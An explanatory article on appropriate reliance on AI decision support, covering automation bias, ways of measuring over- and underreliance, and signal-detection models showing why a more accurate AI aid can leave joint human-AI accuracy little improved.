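# Appropriate reliance on AI decision support, and why a more accurate system does not guarantee it

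## What it means to rely on AI advice

An AI support system gives a person advice, a prediction or a draft, and the person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, judges to gauge whether a defendant will reoffend, and recruiters to sort applicants. The quality of the decision depends on both how often the advice is right and how the person uses it, since a doctor can follow a wrong suggestion or reject a right one. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. A more accurate system does not guarantee this, because people can change how they check the advice when the system changes.

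### Pathologists with an AI assistant

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist looks at a stained slice of tissue and estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells. If the true share is too low for the test, the test can give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment. Pathologists estimate by eye because counting cells takes too long, and they often disagree with one another. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, more than half of them with over 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same experts estimated the percentages again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half the images and clearly wrong on many of the others.

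On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Without a time limit, they missed the true percentage by 13.6 points when working alone and by 11.7 with the AI. Under a ten-second countdown, the error fell from 15.3 points to 12.2.

The researchers then checked whether the experts put each sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. This is a cruder measure, but it matters more in the clinic. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert who had disagreed with the AI about this switched to its side. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake, while the other 38, about 7% of all aided estimates, replaced a correct classification with a wrong one. The switches therefore introduced nine more errors than they corrected. A hospital that tracked only the average error would have missed this, because the AI made the average estimate more accurate.

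The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who were right and then received wrong advice must be higher. However, no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation. The countdown did not make reversals more common (19 with it, 19 without), but the estimates involved were further from the truth, off by 28 points with it and 19 without. With so few cases that difference is only suggestive, though it fits the finding that, across all the images, experts relied more on the AI's number when they were short of time.

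### Reliance, trust and the two ways to go wrong

Reliance is whether a person follows or overrides advice, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do. People can therefore rely on a system they distrust. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues give an example in *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) involving COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience but still base a sentence on its prediction, either for lack of an alternative or to hand off some of the responsibility. Measuring that judge's trust with a questionnaire would give a wrong picture of how the judge behaves in court.

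Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers disagree about how to count either one, in particular about whether agreement counts as reliance when the person would have given the same answer anyway. A person who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, and may well do better than colleagues who think for themselves. By the definitions above, though, that person overrelies whenever the system is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, classes such behaviour as mere compliance, in which the person gets good results without being able to tell good advice from bad.

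Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People commit an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong instruction. Any of the pathologists' reversals that the AI caused were commission errors.

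The effect can be far larger than 7%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. There was no AI, and the researchers chose the errors and their timing, so the figures show how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert but not how often this happens in a working clinic.

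Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in which participants saw numeric predictions about teachers, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that participants never followed the algorithm more than the expert, and that in the study with civil servants they followed it less. This is some evidence against the idea that people defer to machines because they are machines. Overreliance is still possible, because someone who defers too readily to human experts will defer too readily to software as well.

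Designers have to worry about both underreliance and overreliance, and a change that simply makes people more willing to accept advice reduces the first but increases the second.

### The arithmetic

Three numbers determine how often a person with an AI support system ends up right. Let *a* be system accuracy, meaning how often the AI is right when it works alone. Let *r* be the share of right advice that ends in a right decision, and *s* the share of wrong advice that nevertheless does. Then:

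joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

The formula adds the correct decisions made when the advice was right to those made when it was wrong, so it requires no assumptions about psychology. Underreliance lowers *r*, and overreliance lowers *s*.

In an invented example, an AI is right in 80% of cases. Its attentive users end up right 95% of the time when the advice is right, and they catch and correct 60% of its errors. Joint accuracy is 0.76 + 0.12, or 88%, well above the accuracy of the AI alone and, presumably, of the users alone. If the developer then raises the AI's accuracy to 90%, the effect on joint accuracy depends on how the users respond.

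| | System accuracy (*a*) | Right advice ending right (*r*) | Wrong advice ending right (*s*) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Better system, same habits | 90% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Better system, checking lapses | 90% | 98% | 10% | 89.2% |

If people respond to the AI's advice as they did before, a ten-point gain in system accuracy raises joint accuracy by only 3.5 points, though the joint result is still more accurate than the AI alone. If they come to accept nearly all of the advice, the same gain raises joint accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the result is slightly worse than the AI would have achieved alone.

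In 1,000 decisions, the original system errs 200 times. Its users correct 120 of those errors and wrongly override the system in 40 of the 800 cases where its advice was right, a net gain of 80 correct decisions. The better system errs 100 times, but its less careful users correct only 10 of those errors and wrongly override good advice 18 times, a net loss of 8. In general, a person improves on the system only when (1 − *a*) × *s* is larger than *a* × (1 − *r*), where *a* is the system's accuracy, *s* is the share of wrong advice the person corrects, and *r* is the share of right advice the person accepts. As *a* rises, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override, so the person has to be better at telling right advice from wrong to improve on the system.

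The overall rate at which people follow AI advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance because it doesn't distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. These users can reach 100% accuracy if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but their accuracy falls to 33.3% if they only override it when it is right.

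Real values of *r* and *s* can be quite different from the invented ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to make a two-way judgement about used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, which the researchers hoped would help people spot its mistakes. With the extra detail, participants followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The formula then gives a joint accuracy of 62.8% without the detail and 65.0% with it. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and any gain came from people accepting more advice, both right and wrong.

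Both results are also at least ten points below the AI alone, and overreliance is not the main reason. Participants who saw only the overall verdict lost almost 23 points by rejecting right advice and regained only about 10 by overriding wrong advice. These amateur car buyers would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. Whether more acceptance helps or hurts depends on who is the better judge. Mishra and colleagues likewise note that the same shift could have lowered accuracy if the people had been more reliable than the AI.

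The formula treats all errors as equal, but in practice some are often worse than others. A missed cancer and a needless biopsy, for example, are not equally bad, so a patient may be right to prefer a team with slightly lower joint accuracy.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about it in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay on industrial plants and other automated processes. She argued that engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and operators who rarely do the job by hand lose the skill to do it in an emergency.

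Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. As Eckhardt and colleagues quote them, *use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation, *misuse* is overreliance on it and *disuse* is neglect of it. Their fourth term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers who introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, which can lead operators into misuse or disuse. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

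Lee and See concluded from this that designers should follow a rule: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By appropriate they mainly meant that trust should match what the system can do, rising and falling as its capability changes from one situation to another. They recommended showing people the system's past performance, revealing its intermediate results and training people in how reliable it is. They also suggested simplifying the algorithms, and wrote that in some circumstances a less capable system that people understand may be a better choice than a more capable one they do not. In terms of the formula, a designer would give up some *a* for a higher *s*. Lee and See left the size of that trade as a question for research.

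In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias, focusing mainly on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review in more detail. Of the 13,821 papers found in the search, 74 met the criteria, and most of these found that decision support improved people's performance overall. Four similar healthcare experiments allowed a direct comparison between people who received wrong computer advice and people who received none. People given wrong advice made 231 wrong decisions out of 427, compared with 172 out of 407 for those given no advice. When the experiments were pooled, wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26%.

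In four other studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, people switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases, a range that includes the pathologists' 7%. In one of the four, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, even though they abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases.

Goddard also collected what was then known about remedies, and the list anticipates much of the later research:

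- Accountability. In two studies people were more vigilant when the experimenters made them answerable for their decisions. In another this had no effect, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.
- Training. Some work suggested that it helps people recognise a system's mistakes, but one study found no effect on automation bias. The evidence was clearer for complacency, the related problem of people not watching closely enough.
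- The position of advice on the screen. Clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the system displayed it prominently.
- Updated confidence levels. People relied on a system more appropriately when it gave a current confidence level with each piece of advice than when it gave one fixed figure for the system as a whole.
- Information instead of recommendations. A display that reports the state of things may do less damage when it is wrong than one that issues a command, because a command lets a hurried person skip a step of their own reasoning.

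Most of these entries rest on one to three experiments. Several of the experiments come from aviation, and a pilot watching instruments has a rather different task from a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. Goddard also notes that the researchers rarely stated how accurate their systems were. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a remedy that works on a system that errs one time in five would also work on one that errs one time in fifty.

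## How appropriate reliance is measured

When a doctor and an AI give the same diagnosis, an observer can't tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or would have reached that diagnosis alone. Most experiments therefore have participants judge the case unaided, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. If the answer changes, the advice probably influenced it. In a one-step experiment, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once, so researchers can't distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who would have agreed with it anyway.

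The two-step design comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argued in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that research on AI advice needs it too, because without a first answer researchers can't tell what the person would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experimental papers, of which 20 used a design with two or more steps and four used a one-step design (some used both).

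Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) studied one-step decisions instead, because many real decisions include no unaided first answer and people may stick to an answer they have already given. The extra step can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, participants who answered first followed less of the advice and ended up less accurate than those who saw it from the start.

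### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

A hypothetical example can illustrate most of the measures. A person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and initially gets 70 right. The AI's advice is right for 80 of the same decisions. After seeing the advice, the person answers again and gets 76 right.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
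| Right | Right | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. Here it is 82%, made up of 69 cases in which both were right and 13 in which both were wrong. But in 68 of those 82 cases, the person's first answer already matched the advice, so the high figure mostly reflects the tendency of the person and the AI to give the same answer in the first place.

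The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Here it is 16%. Ten of the 16 changes replaced a mistake with the AI's right answer, and four replaced a right answer with the AI's mistake. In the other two, the person changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. The switch fraction would be the same if all 16 changes had been for the worse, because it doesn't measure whether a change improved the answer.

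When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 35%. The pathologist has moved 15 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it in full. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close. A pathologist who starts at 39%, sees 40% and ends at 42% has a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

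None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. If the true share of tumour cells was 22%, the pathologist who gave the advice a weight of 0.75 made a good estimate much worse.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that count only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. They exclude the other cases because the person doesn't have to choose between the two there.

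relative AI reliance = cases where the person corrected a wrong first answer by following right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right first answer against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 10/20, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. Both are much lower than the share of right advice that ended in a right decision (*r* in the formula for joint accuracy), which is 69/80, or 86%. That share counts as successes 59 cases in which the AI only confirmed what the person already thought.

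Either number is easy to misread alone. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both. In each case the two scores add up to 100%, because the person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. Only a sum above 100% suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. The sum in the example is 110%, which shows only a little discernment.

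In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its answer in 29.6% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (relative AI reliance). They kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance), which the researchers took to mean that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But these participants also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whether or not the advice was correct. Their accuracy was slightly lower after the advice (53.9%) than before it (55.5%). In a second group, which also saw the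 words that had most influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, with little difference in relative self-reliance.

### Three ways to label the same case

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes three views of how to label them. The last column adds the number of cases of each combination in the invented example.

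| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial underreliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
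| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | No label | Detrimental underreliance | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 59 |

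The traditional view doesn't take the person's first answer into account, so it also works for one-step experiments. The appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' own, leaves out cases in which the AI confirms the first answer. Cabitza and colleagues developed the dominance view to capture how technology influences people, for better or worse. Its terms are confusing alongside those of the other views. For example, it uses "beneficial overreliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but overreliance usually means following wrong advice, which can't be beneficial.

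The choice of view can change a study's result. In the example, the person ended up wrong in 13 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, so on the traditional view the rate of overreliance is 65%. On the appropriateness view it is 40%, because the person switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only four of ten cases. The difference comes from the nine cases in the top row, where the person and the AI made the same mistake. Calling these overreliance seems harsh, since the person would apparently have been wrong anyway. But ignoring them seems too generous, since a doctor unsure of a diagnosis might have asked a colleague if the AI had not agreed. The three answers alone can't settle this, so researchers would need a comparison group that answers twice without advice.

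Ten of the 22 papers took the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view and two took the dominance view, so a reader can't safely compare rates of overreliance between papers without checking the definitions. The review also found that 20 of the 22 used novices as participants, so it is uncertain how far the rates apply to professionals.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

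Even within one view, counting cases can suggest the wrong change in reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in published experiments. People with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the AI more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. The invented example has the same problem. Its joint accuracy of 76% lies between the person's 70% and the AI's 80%, but on the traditional view there are 13 cases of overreliance and 11 of underreliance.

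Guo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected score. Researchers can set the scores to penalize worse mistakes more heavily. The *reliance level* is how often a decision-maker picks the AI's answer when it differs from the person's first answer. A person whose level is lower than the rational decision-maker's underrelies on the AI, and a person whose level is higher overrelies.

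In the example, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the rational decision-maker can always work out who is right.

| Decision-maker | Sides with the AI | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the AI | 30 of 30 | 80 |
| Rational decision-maker | 20 of 30 | 90 |
| Rational decision-maker who may side with the AI only 14 times | 14 of 30 | 84 |
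| The real person | 14 of 30 | 76 |

The real person falls 14 decisions short of the best possible result, and the third row shows how that shortfall divides into two losses. Six of those decisions are *reliance loss*, because someone who sides with the AI only 14 times must miss at least six of the 20 cases in which it was right, however well they choose. The other eight are *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational decision-maker and the better of the person and the AI alone (here 90 − 80 = 10), which gives 0.6 and 0.8. By their definition this person underrelies, but persuading the person to follow the AI more often would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

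The split changes how to interpret some well-known results. Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice did not improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good. They needed help recognising the questions it was likely to get wrong.

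A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment found a flaw in the task. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding the human answers to the AI's, so there was hardly any room for a person and the AI together to beat the AI alone. Researchers who calculate this possible gain before recruiting participants can avoid running an experiment that is almost certain to find little benefit from combining the two.

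A third reanalysis covered an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This fits the image-labelling experiment, where answering first made people follow the advice at a rate closer to the AI's accuracy but made them worse at choosing which advice to follow.

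The weak point of the method is the rational decision-maker's score. Almost every case in these experiments is unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main calculation instead assumes that the rational decision-maker knows how each case turned out. No real person knows this, so the calculation overstates the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held in a more cautious version that groups similar cases. The finding that discrimination was the main problem in the LSAT experiment is therefore more secure than any estimate of the size of the discrimination loss. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, which doesn't suit a pathologist who settles on a number in between.

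### How much advice people follow, and which

Schoeffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction without requiring people to answer before they see the advice. They separate the quantity of reliance, the share of advice people follow, from its quality, how well people choose which advice to follow. The quantity sets the range of accuracy people can reach, and the quality determines where they fall within that range.

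The users in the earlier example, who follow two thirds of an AI's advice, can end up anywhere between 33.3% and 100% accuracy. A more accurate AI narrows this range and raises the share of advice that people must follow to beat it. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person who overrides all ten errors gets those ten decisions right, but must also follow the AI's advice in more than 80 of the other cases to beat it. So anyone who follows 80% or less of this AI's advice can't beat it, however good their judgement. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is only 40%.

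People who cannot tell right advice from wrong still become more accurate as they follow more of it, provided that the AI is right more than half the time. A rise in joint accuracy therefore does not prove that a new design has helped people judge the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary changes to an interface for an AI that is right 70% of the time. At first, people follow half of its advice at random and are right 50% of the time. One change leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. The other leads them to follow 90%, and they are wrong every time they override the AI. Joint accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. A company that measured only accuracy would think the two designs equally good, though people catch all of the AI's errors with the first and accept nearly all of its advice with the second.

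To tell such cases apart, Schoeffer and colleagues score quality from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given quantity, to 1, for the highest. The first interface would score 1 and the second 0. Their formula makes the score depend on the AI's accuracy in some cases, although they describe it as independent and use it to compare experiments. When the share of advice people follow is larger than the share that is correct, choosing at random which advice to follow gives a score equal to the AI's error rate. Participants in two of the experiments scored 0.29 and 0.53, where random choice would have scored about 0.33 and 0.43, so part of the gap comes from the AIs' different error rates. It would be safer to report each score alongside the score for random choice.

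Schoeffer and colleagues also define overreliance and underreliance in their own way. Under their definition, people overrely if they follow a larger share of the advice than is correct, and underrely if they follow a smaller share. The person in the invented example agrees with 82% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and so overrelies slightly. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the same person underrelies. The results differ mainly because Schoeffer and colleagues count the nine cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, while Guo and colleagues leave them out.

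### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Nearly all of these measures judge reliance by how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and consider it a poor standard because it makes appropriate behavior partly a matter of luck. They propose *strategy-graded* reliance instead, which means deferring to the AI when it is expected to perform better than the person would alone.

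Judging reliance by outcome and judging it by strategy can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a radiologist might disagree with an AI about 100 scans. The AI is right on 90 of them, and nothing in the scans or the advice distinguishes the ten it gets wrong. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which leads to ten wrong decisions. The radiologist then overrelied ten times and has a relative self-reliance of 0% when graded by outcome, but did nothing wrong when graded by strategy. Schemmer and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is better on average, and that choosing case by case makes sense only if some errors follow a pattern people can learn.

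Strategy grading is also difficult because it requires an estimate of how well the AI and the person would each do on similar cases, and the verdict depends on which cases count as similar. For example, an AI that is more accurate than a radiologist overall may be less accurate on blurred scans, which would make following it a good strategy in general but a bad one for those scans. If the researcher has only overall averages, a radiologist who follows the AI without ever looking at the scans also gets a good grade, as long as the AI is better on average.

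The standards suit different purposes. A hospital choosing between two interfaces should judge them by outcomes over many cases, because patients bear the consequences of wrong decisions even when the doctors' strategy was sound, and luck largely evens out. When the hospital reviews one doctor's mistake, it should ask what the doctor could have known at the time. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is based on outcomes, so it describes a good set of results better than a good decision.

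### Is beating both the right goal?

Schemmer and colleagues also chose a threshold for appropriate reliance: the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. They call this *synergy*, though many researchers call it complementarity. The person in the invented example does not meet this standard, because their 76% accuracy with the AI is better than their 70% alone but worse than the AI's 80%.

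Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy should not be a goal in itself. Their clearest counterexample is a perfect AI. No human-AI team can outperform it, so synergy is impossible, yet a person who always defers to it is part of a very reliable process. Synergy also doesn't guarantee reliability. A person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 55% of the time achieve synergy if they reach 58% together, but that is still too inaccurate for medical diagnosis.

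Researchers can establish synergy only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to follow the AI's advice. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. A tiny gain counts as synergy just as much as a large one, even if it takes hours of extra checking.

Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating synergy as evidence that a decision process is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A record of synergy on past cases gives a patient some reason to accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with an AI, because it indicates that the doctor and the AI correct each other's mistakes. They call synergy "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it strengthens the case that the process is reliable but isn't what makes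 it reliable. Other evidence includes tests under the conditions in which a hospital will use the system, training in how the AI fails, and checks after each software update.

The argument about a perfect AI also applies to a highly accurate one. If an AI is right 99% of the time, synergy can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and an experiment would need a very large number of cases to detect it. Failure to show synergy with such a system would be weak evidence that people were using it badly. The proposal is less helpful when the evidence conflicts. Ferrario and colleagues hold that the weight of each kind of evidence depends on the context, so a hospital with excellent training and monitoring but no synergy would still have to decide for itself whether its doctors should keep the final say.

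## Why a more accurate system can leave joint decisions little better

How much a person can add to an AI's advice depends on how good each is alone and how the person combines the two judgments. Engineers worked on this problem with alarms and warning lights decades before modern AI. They used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions from the 1940s, which lets researchers estimate the most an ideal user could gain from a better system.

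### Sensitivity and the cutoff

Suppose an airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides whether each one contains a weapon. Bags with weapons look more suspicious on average, but some harmless bags look suspicious and some weapons are hard to see. Signal detection theory represents how suspicious each bag looks to the screener as a number. In the standard version, the numbers for harmless bags form one bell curve, and the numbers for bags with weapons form another of the same width, further to the right. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the screener can't tell the two kinds of bag apart, and at a d′ of 3 the curves overlap only a little.

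The screener also needs a cutoff, and says yes to every bag whose number is above it. A *hit* is a yes to a bag with a weapon, and a *false alarm* is a yes to a harmless one. With a d′ of 1.5 and a cutoff halfway between the two centres, the screener has a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. Lowering the cutoff by half a standard deviation raises the hit rate to 89%, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. The screener is now more willing to say yes, but no better at recognising weapons. The best cutoff depends on how common weapons are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

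Researchers can work back from the two rates to the sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the screener, 77% becomes 0.75 and 23% becomes −0.75, so the difference, d′, is 1.5. The same calculation works for an alarm or an AI that gives yes-or-no advice. If both kinds of case are equally common and the cutoff is halfway, a d′ of 1.5 means being right 77% of the time, and a d′ of 3 means 93%.

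### Tuning an alarm for the person who checks it

According to Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, engineers usually chose the cutoff that gave an alarm itself the best record of detections and false alarms. Their analysis of workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an operator checks an alert before acting on it, showed that this cutoff does not give the best results for the alarm and the operator together.

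In a hypothetical plant, 100 of 1,000 checks involve a real fault. The operator looks only at the checks that set off the alarm, confirms every real fault among them and dismisses 95% of the false alarms.

| Alarm setting | Faults missed by the alarm | False alarms | Alarm's own errors | Errors after the operator's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 45 | 65 | 22 |
| Loose | 5 | 180 | 185 | 14 |

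The alarm's sensitivity is the same at both settings (a d′ of about 2.5). It makes far fewer errors on its own at the strict setting. The operator and alarm together do better at the loose setting, because the operator can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a fault that the alarm missed.

This advantage is easily lost, because the loose setting produces 275 alerts instead of 125. If the extra work led the operator to dismiss just one real fault in ten, the total would rise to about 24 errors. Sorkin and Woods likewise found that overall performance depends heavily on how the alarm's setting interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. They thought performance could improve greatly if engineers considered the operator's workload when choosing the setting.

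### The most a person could gain

In many jobs the person examines every case and sees the evidence as well as the advice. Robinson and Sorkin modeled this situation, also in 1985. In their model, the person's sensitivity stays the same, but their cutoff is low after the aid says yes and high after it says no. A screener whose aid has flagged a bag therefore needs less evidence of their own to call it dangerous. The more reliable the aid, the further apart the two cutoffs should be.

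The ideal distance is easy to work out when both kinds of case are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the aid is as reliable when its answer is yes as when it is no. From the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a later experiment, each cutoff should then move away from the halfway point by:

shift = ln(odds that the aid is right) / d′ of the person

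Suppose a screener has a d′ of 1.5 and an aid has a d′ of 3. The aid is right 93% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 14 to 1, and the screener's cutoff should shift by 1.76 standard deviations. After the aid flags a bag, the screener should overrule it only if the bag looks at least one standard deviation less suspicious than the average harmless bag. The table gives the results for a screener who shifts the cutoff by exactly the right amount for each aid, with this aid and with one that is no better than the screener.

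| Aid alone | Screener alone | Right advice ending right (*r*) | Wrong advice ending right (*s*) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3% | 77.3% | 94.2% | 47.3% | 83.5% |
| 93.3% | 77.3% | 99.4% | 15.7% | 93.8% |

With the stronger aid, the ideal screener corrects only 16% of the aid's errors. To correct more of them, the screener would have to override an even larger number of the aid's right answers.

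Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible joint sensitivity for many combinations of person and aid. They found a formula that fits the results closely:

best joint d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

A person gains a great deal from a much stronger aid but can add almost nothing to it. If the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1.5, together they can reach about 1.96. If the aid's d′ is 3.0, they can reach at most about 3.15, which raises accuracy from 93% for the aid alone to 94%. The formula is an approximation and gives slightly higher values than the table.

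The 0.3 is the value that fitted best, and it accounts for the information lost when an aid reduces its evidence to a yes or no. If the aid passed on all its evidence and the person weighed it perfectly, the last term would disappear, and the two results would be 2.12 and 3.35.

Improving a weak aid may also achieve little. For a person with a d′ of 1, Meyer and Kuchar put the best joint d′ at about 1.08 when the aid's d′ is 0.5, and at about 1.3 when the aid's d′ is 1. That improvement in the aid raises its accuracy by nine points (from 60% to 69%), but raises the best possible joint accuracy by less than four (from 71% to 74%).

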